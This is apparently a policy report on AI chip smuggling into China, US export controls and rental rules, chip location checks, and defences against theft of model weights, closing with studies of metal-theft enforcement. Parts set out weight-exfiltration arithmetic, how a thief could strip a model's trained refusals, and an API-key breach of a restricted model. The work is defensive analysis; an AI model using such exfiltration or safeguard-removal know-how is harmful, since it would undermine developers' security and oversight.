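In the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they built a probabilistic model from press reports, allowing for doubts about those reports and extrapolating to unreported cases. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, with a range of 1% to 40%.

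Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. This total fits their model, but they call the data patchy, and sellers may exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice. Elsewhere they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but their model supports only the weaker claim that this is more likely than not.

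The prices are better evidence than the total of how scarce the chips were in China. Chinese buyers paid little more for smuggled chips than lawful buyers paid in the United States, and sellers delivered them within weeks. If the controls had made H100s scarce in China, buyers would have had to pay much more or wait much longer.

### From a purchase order to an arrest

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No court has yet tested the allegations.

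The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one of the transactions, in which Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. Prosecutors say that Lui and others gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not require a licence at the time. A packing list shows the 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian government official soon afterwards, long before the arrest, to say that all 27 had gone on to China.

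Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, which would put the price at about $35,000 a chip. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies in 2024, enough for about 5,000 chips at that price. One small company may therefore have supplied half the minimum in Grunewald and Fist's range for that year, so the true total was probably well above that minimum.

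Investigators built the case from bank records and emails. The alleged scheme ran from 2023 until at least August 2024, so more than two years passed before the arrest. Buyers in China could have used the chips throughout that time, and by the time of the arrest the H100 was no longer Nvidia's best product.

Lui could face 20 years or more in prison if convicted on every count, but sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Much larger cases are pending. In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. He pleaded not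 guilty.

### Why enforcement alone fell short

In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The year before, it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit what it can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget.

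Chip companies know more than BIS about their customers but have had little reason to investigate them. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so it faces less legal risk if it doesn't learn where its chips end up. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

Shell companies and resale abroad make smuggling harder to detect. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes ALX Solutions, a California company that prosecutors call a front. It allegedly made at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia and was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China rather than by the stated users. A supplier that compared the payer with the stated user could have noticed the mismatch. But once a reseller has the servers, the original seller may never hear of them again.

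BIS also moved slowly once it had a suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, made deals with Nvidia reportedly worth $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, put Megaspeed on the Entity List about a year later.

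Fines have to be large to make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose a company makes a profit of *m* on each dollar of goods it sells illegally, has a chance *q* of getting caught, and then pays a fine of *k* dollars per dollar of goods. Breaking the law pays on average if

*m* > *q* × *k*.

BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) gives two recent values of *k*, the fine divided by the value of the illegal shipments. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million over shipments worth $126 million, so *k* was 2, the legal maximum. Bosch, which had reported its own violations, paid about $36 million over $72 million of sensors and software, so *k* was 0.5. If we assume a 30% profit margin for illustration, the maximum fine would deter a company that expects at least a 15% chance of getting caught. A fine on Bosch's scale would deter it only if that chance were at least 60%.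 Neither fine would deter a shell company that can close before it has to pay.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports, in order to raise *q*. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

### Checking where a chip is

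Another way to raise the chance of detection is to have the chip prove its own location. In the version based on pings, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds came from no further away than

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

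If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow network can delay the reply and make an honest owner fail this location test, but it cannot make a distant chip look close.

If Earthmade's servers had needed to pass such a test, the first 27 would have failed within days of leaving Malaysia. The manufacturers would then have had a reason to refuse Earthmade's later orders, though the test could not have brought the first servers back. It would also do nothing about rented computing, because location alone does not reveal who is using a chip.

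The Chip Security Act would require similar checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be pings or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. This criticism is fair, and the bill's effect will depend heavily on which mechanism the department chooses.

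The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

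Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use software that can track where its processors are. This requirement covers the customers most likely to rent chips to Chinese firms, but it may not cover a reseller like Earthmade, which bought servers from a manufacturer and sold them on.

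### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent computing power instead of smuggling the chip. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether renting computing power to that entity counted. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, Chinese companies therefore appeared to be free to rent computing power from restricted chips, and Southeast Asian countries rose quickly up the list of chip importers.

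The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance's project alone had about a quarter as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the total smuggled in 2024, and its chips were newer and faster.

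Rented chips are in some ways easier to control than sold ones. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told BIS that a seller controls only a chip's first destination, while a cloud company can switch off a customer's access at any time. They advised using this power against large customers on the Entity List and opposed banning whole countries.

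#### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or about 20 other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or about 750 H100s. Even if each B200 counted as only one H100, ByteDance's reported project would be 48 times the limit.

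The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts renting restricted amounts to such companies will need a licence, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence. BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by using two connected buildings. Rentals spread over unconnected data centres would be harder to catch.

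Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. US-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. Under this rule, Earthmade would have needed a licence to ship to the foreign customer it named in Malaysia. It could still have lied on the application, but BIS could have checked the customer before the servers left.

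The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice could cite this change of position in court.

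#### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented chips, but it has not become law. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the Match Act (which concerns chipmaking equipment) and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI companies, so Congress may settle part of the question through that bill.

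Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the three bills on 3 December, the last step before the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule on foreign data centres | Licences for chips that serve restricted companies | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
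| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on exported chips | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote use | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit authority over rented chips | Passed by the House; not yet law |

### What chip controls can do about misuse

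Controls on chips can limit who trains a very large model. Training time is roughly

*T* = *C* / (*u* × *P*),

where *C* is the number of operations the training needs, *P* is the hardware's top speed and *u* is the share of that speed achieved in practice. BIS's measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the new limit works out to about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A presidential order in 2023 used 10²⁶ operations to mark out the next generation of large models. If 40% of the top speed is achievable, a company that stayed at the limit would need more than ten years to reach that figure. ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia could do it in under three months.

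The controls can also limit how widely a government or company uses an existing model. Running thousands of AI agents at once takes many chips, so a shortage would affect a state that wanted to automate its hacking on a large scale.

These controls do not stop a person with an ordinary account from misusing a service. The scammers who used ChatGPT to write friendly messages about golf were running their requests on chips that OpenAI was using lawfully. A criminal who prefers an open-weight model may need only one server, which costs less than $300,000 at the price Earthmade paid and far less to rent for a few hours. One server is a tiny fraction of the amount that requires a licence. Heim and Egan likewise saw little strategic danger in a small number of chips.

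Chip controls also do not distinguish between harmful and harmless work. The November rule makes one exception, for data centres used only to recommend products or content. Otherwise, a Chinese company that wants to train a translation model faces the same limit as a company that wants to train one to find software flaws.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Chip makers and some researchers argue that the controls cost US companies sales and push China to build its own chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and in July it said that restrictions on overseas data centres could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies could drive customers to countries with weaker rules, where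 the United States would have less influence over them. The Chinese government says the controls have strengthened its domestic industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

The Trump administration partly accepted this argument. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It said the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggling in 2024. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. If the sales had gone ahead, they would have increased China's computing power by far more than ending all smuggling would have reduced it.

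China wanted to replace US chips before the controls began. In 2014, four years before the United States started tightening its rules, the Chinese government adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The controls may still speed up that effort, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. But selling chips to China may not slow it down much. The House committee quotes a Chinese industry leader, Wei Shaojun, who said the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better".

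Chinese developers have so far been slow to switch to Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used them for training. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The argument for selling chips to China is also weaker while chips are scarce, because the factory capacity and memory used to make them could supply other customers instead. It will get stronger if supply catches up with demand.

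The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the government allow more exports without increasing smuggling. Under the November rule, a foreign buyer in Malaysia or Brazil currently needs a licence even if its chips can be tracked. BIS could test the idea by exempting buyers in one of the five countries if software regularly verified the location of their chips and their data centres disclosed who was renting the chips. It could then use surprise inspections to check whether the chips were where the software reported.

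## Protecting model weights

Model weights are harder to police than chips. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and notice if some are missing, but weights are a file, and a thief can copy it without removing the original.

| | Chip | Account | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No, and few factories can make another | People can share a login, but every request still goes through the provider | Yes, any number of times and at almost no cost |
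| Does the owner notice a loss? | Yes, though a seller may never learn where a sold chip went | Often, from unusual use or an unexpected bill | Perhaps not, because the original is still there |
| Can the supplier switch it off? | Not usually | Yes, within minutes | No |
| Can the owner recover it? | Yes, if the authorities seize it | Yes, by changing the password or key | Police can delete a copy, but nobody can be sure it was the last |
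| What could an inspector find? | A serial number, shipping papers, a building with a large power supply | Login, payment and usage records | A file that fits on an ordinary disk, or traces of its transfer |

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report. The contractors did not reach the weights. If they had copied them, Anthropic could not have ended their access by canceling a key.

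### Why prevention matters more than recovery

Seizing a stolen weights file achieves little if another copy survives, whereas seizing a smuggled chip always takes some computing power away from the smuggler. Suppose police have a 90% chance of finding and deleting each copy of the file, independently of the others. With *n* copies, their chance of deleting all of them is 0.9ⁿ, or about 35% for ten copies and 0.5% for fifty.

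The threat of punishment still deters some people. An employee who fears losing their career may decide not to steal weights, and a law-abiding cloud company would not knowingly run a stolen model. But courts have little power over a foreign intelligence service, and imprisoning a thief does not recover the weights. A weight thief also needs to succeed only once, whereas a chip smuggler has to repeat the crime with every shipment, so investigators may be able to stop later ones.

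Unlike a paying customer, someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the provider's filters, which run on the provider's own computers. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the altered model widely. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a thief who took the public model would also have the restricted one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

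### What a thief would still need

A stolen model needs hardware to run on. A model with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, fills 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need 13 chips. Two eight-chip servers like the ones Earthmade bought would be enough, and would cost less than $600,000.

Electricity and chip time add little to this for a small group. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, put the cost of running a frontier model at under $5 per million tokens. Current models may cost more to run, but Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a thief could pay several times RAND's figure and still pay less than a customer.

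A shortage of chips would make it harder to run a stolen model at scale, but it hinders training a new model even more. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026). That is too few to train such a model, by his account, but enough to run many copies of an existing one. Nothing in the article suggests that DeepSeek has tried to steal weights. However, theft is more attractive to a laboratory that is short of chips, because stolen weights let it skip training, which needs the most chips.

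The thief must also know the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information, many employees need it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Running a very large model across several servers also takes some engineering skill. These requirements would stop many fraudsters but probably not an experienced hacking group.

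Stolen weights also lose value over time, because the developer keeps improving its models and the thief has only one fixed version. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the know-how for building better models is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, so nobody can take all of it in one file. A thief could therefore copy a model without learning how to build its successor. If open-weight models reach the same ability about five months later, as they did in the AISI comparison described earlier, most of the extra harm from the theft would occur within those months.

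### How companies keep weights from leaving

The simplest defence is to let fewer people reach the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can ease this conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, but it fails if the company leaves a less protected copy elsewhere on its network.

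A second defence is to require two people to approve any direct access to the weights, so that a thief cannot succeed by bribing or deceiving one employee. Anthropic had adopted this rule by May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. The rule gives less protection against an intruder who has taken over the system that records the approvals.

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them, and an intruder who controls the server might read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip proves that it is genuine and running approved software, receives the key, and decrypts the weights only inside its own protected memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, though it was not ready for production in 2024.

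The hardware still has gaps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection. Commercial chips are also not designed to resist attackers with physical access. Changing this takes years because chip makers have to build the protections into new designs.

#### Limits on outgoing data

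The fourth defence relies on the weights being large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than that over the network, whatever technique they used. Ten gigabytes is a hundredth of the 1-terabyte model.

For a model with *N* parameters of *b* bytes each, and a connection that carries *r* bits a second, the transfer time is

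*t* = 8 × *N* × *b* / *r*.

A 1-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

The slower transfer gives the company time to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that its monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting the theft on any given day:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1 terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
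| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 99.5% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 95% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 62% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.9% |

Monitoring this weak would almost never catch the fastest theft but almost always catch the slowest. A thief who completed the slow transfer would also have used up about three of the roughly five months before open-weight models caught up. A compressed copy would take less time, so the company has to base the limit on the smallest useful copy. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so physical searches and locked server rooms matter too.

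Outgoing data is difficult to limit on a public service, which has to send answers to its customers. If a conversation produces 50 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it uses 1,600 bits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second would allow only about 600 conversations at once. A million conversations would need 1.6 gigabits a second, enough to move the whole model in under an hour and a half.

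Compressing answers allows a tighter limit on outgoing data, because ordinary text shrinks far more than weights do. If answers could be compressed tenfold, the same million conversations would fit within 160 megabits a second, and stealing the model at that rate would take about 14 hours. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a very strict limit and having it send short hints to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing answers came from the model, to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

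RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and barely disruptive to lawful work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different kind of system, because a strict limit can work for an unreleased model used by a few hundred researchers but not for a service with a million simultaneous users.

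### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways an attacker might try to obtain a model's weights. It then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Current proposals use these levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login and access records |
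| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits built into hardware; confidential computing; four layers |
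| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

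Thiergart and colleagues lead a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard, published in March 2026, is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would require companies to keep the weights in sealed sections of an isolated network, each within one building and with a hardware limit on outgoing data. Data too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted disks under guard.

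The task force admits that training a model across several sites, which companies increasingly do, may be infeasible under its rules because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The isolated network also could not serve models to the public. The standard is therefore mainly for protecting models that a company uses internally, including those it may soon rely on to do AI research.

#### What the companies claim

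Companies usually make some commitment to protect model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 company policies cover weight security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. A written commitment may not match what a company does, as Stelling and colleagues warn about their own scores.

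Anthropic has published more detail than most. Its August 2026 report lists ten controls, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, physical security keys for login and a rule that computers run only approved programs. The company designed the controls to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and it says no frontier developer can currently do so. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls to rely on.

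Outside reviewers mostly agree with this description but are less comfortable with it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of companies' internal models, places frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, since the rule about approved programs belongs to that level. However, Anthropic limits outgoing data through the network, and SL4 requires hardware to enforce those limits. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI.

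In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should no longer treat attacks by states as outside the scope of its precautions. The argument is strongest for an unreleased system that the report calls Model 2, whose theft Mowshowitz says would be extremely bad. Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than it now claims to meet, under which theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

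*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends giving stronger protection first to internal models that are more dangerous than the company's public ones, such as versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly. This seems sensible, because such models have the longest lead over open-weight ones and don't need to serve millions of customers. OpenAI's policy already requires additional security for models that reach "Critical" capability, even if the company never releases them. GPT-6 Cyber has since reached that level for hacking, so the requirement now applies. However, when the essay appeared in mid-2026, the policy was vague about what the additional security would be.

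Anthropic expects weight theft to become relatively more attractive as stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make other ways of getting at its models more expensive. Anthropic also has more places to protect as it rents new data centres, and some operators have better security than others.

#### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Intruders had accessed other data at large AI companies, including Microsoft's email and, in 2023, OpenAI's internal messages. Reported failures at Anthropic in early 2026 allowed unauthorized access to Mythos Preview and exposed early information about it and Claude Code's source code. None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights.

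This record is mildly reassuring about criminals, who would have reason to sell or publish what they stole, but it is weak evidence about states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would probably keep quiet, because publishing it would alert the owner and give rivals the same capability.

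People with authorised copies of model weights have leaked them. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, whose weights Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy online. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 17 minutes.

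In the second case, in January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of its models. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source. Mistral could confirm that the model was its own, but it could not get every copy back.

Vetting users is much less risky when the developer keeps the weights. Like today's access tiers, Meta's approval process required applicants to show that they were suitable. But each approved researcher received the whole model, so one breach of trust ended the restriction for everyone. Companies in Project Glasswing send requests to Mythos without receiving its weights, and Anthropic can close the account of a member who shares access.

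### When developers publish the weights

A developer that publishes its weights deliberately gives up access control. It cannot withdraw the model later, and a safety update reaches only those who choose to install it.

Publishing model weights also has advantages. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to another company, and security teams can use it without waiting for approval. No government order could have taken a downloaded model away from its users, as the June order did with Fable 5. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions an open letter that summer on the importance of open-weight models. Transformer, however, raises the concern that Chinese companies' habit of publishing weights could spread dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists.

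Unlike the victim of a theft, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first try to make the model less useful for attacks. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% with the material to 81% without it. The model therefore failed about twice as many of the tasks.

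But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the removal took away 9.5 points of a potential 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. That takes data, skill and computing power, so the removal still makes misuse harder for people who lack them. The removal's effect should last longer than that of a trained refusal, which further training can undo without teaching the model anything new.

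#### What is left for bans and tiers to protect

The effect of a ban or an access tier depends on how far the best open-weight model trails the restricted one. AISI's comparison put that gap at about five months. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Transformer judged that it still trailed frontier American models. The blogger who wrote about Anthropic's August report considers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which would make the gap about two months, but gives no test results. The true gap probably differs from one skill to another.

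For fraud, the gap between open-weight and frontier models may hardly matter. Open-weight models can already write a friendly message to a stranger, so banning a scammer from ChatGPT does not take that ability away. It does remove a convenient service, and misusers seem to value convenience. The golf-themed scam network used ChatGPT although free alternatives existed, and hundreds of people paid for Poison Claude. Not all misusers therefore move to open-weight models, even where those models are good enough.

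For hacking, the gap matters more and can shrink suddenly. In a single release, the Kimi series went from solving a third of one test to four-fifths. An access tier that kept those skills from attackers in September protected much less after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

An open release gives everyone a model that is usually some months behind the newest, while a theft could give one group the newest model at once. If a state stole Mythos and kept it secret, Anthropic's bans would still work against ordinary criminals, who couldn't get the stolen copy. If the thief published it, the bans and access tiers protecting that model would lose most of their effect within days. Because one theft could undo years of customer vetting, weight security has to improve along with account checks.

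Developers that intend to publish a model's weights could first offer it only as a hosted service, with filters, logs and bans, and let security teams use it to find and repair software flaws. Any misuse they detected would also help them decide which of the model's skills to reduce before publishing the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching it, which is too little time for most organisations to repair much. A delay of several months would give them a better chance, though the developer might lose users to a competitor that published sooner.

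## What combined measures did in older illicit markets

AI companies and governments have combined bans with new rules of sale for little more than a year, and nobody has yet measured how much misuse the combination prevents. In older illicit markets, authorities also pursued offenders, changed the rules for lawful sellers or did both, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Metal theft in England and Wales

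Thieves who strip copper cable from railways or lead from church roofs need a scrap dealer to buy it. Metal theft in England and Wales rose with world metal prices until 2011, and the authorities then put pressure on dealers in stages. Operation Tornado, led by the British Transport Police, began in the north-east in January 2012 and covered both countries by September. More than 80% of dealers joined, agreeing to ask cash sellers for identification and keep copies for a year, while police concentrated on the dealers they trusted least. In December 2012 the government banned cash payments for scrap. From October 2013 the Scrap Metal Dealers Act required every dealer to hold a council licence, verify sellers and keep records.

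Recorded metal thefts fell 74%, from 62,075 in the year to March 2013 to 15,947 in the year to March 2020, according to the Home Office's *Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 Post Implementation Review* (2022). Robbery and vehicle crime rose over the same years, so the fall was not just part of a general trend. But police forces began counting metal thefts separately only in April 2012, when Operation Tornado was already running in some areas, and metal prices had been falling since 2011.

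Morgan, Hoare and Byron (2015), in *An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft*, tried to separate the effect of the measures from that of metal prices. They used thefts that electricity and telecoms companies reported in ten regions between 2010 and 2013. Thefts averaged 47 per region per month before Tornado started and 24 afterwards. Using a statistical model, they attributed about 14 of the 23 fewer thefts to the measures, a fall of roughly 30%, and the rest to cheaper copper and whatever was reducing other kinds of theft.

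The model is less helpful on how long the effect lasted. Morgan and colleagues write that thefts fell faster once the measures began, but their main estimates point the other way. They imply that after *t* months the measures had changed the number of thefts per region per month by

−14.5 + 2.3*t*,

which reaches zero after about six months. Nobody should take that as a forecast, because the model measures the effect against an earlier trend that bends downwards ever more steeply. In one of their checks, which treats time differently, the monthly change has the opposite sign. The initial drop appears in every version, but the later course depends on how the model handles time.

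Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues (2020), in *Prices, Policing and Policy*, had a better comparison. They took the thefts that the British Transport Police recorded and compared 33 police areas that adopted Tornado by June 2012 with ten that waited until September. In the early areas, monthly thefts per 10,000 people fell from 0.032 to 0.020. In the late areas they barely moved, from 0.028 to 0.027. The difference between the two changes is

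(0.020 − 0.032) − (0.027 − 0.028) = −0.011,

or about 35% of the earlier average. This result is significant only at the 10% level. The effect was also concentrated in May and June, and the estimate for July and August is close to zero, although the late areas had still not joined. Tornado was voluntary, so dealers could drop out without penalty, and after one of the larger companies withdrew others may have followed.

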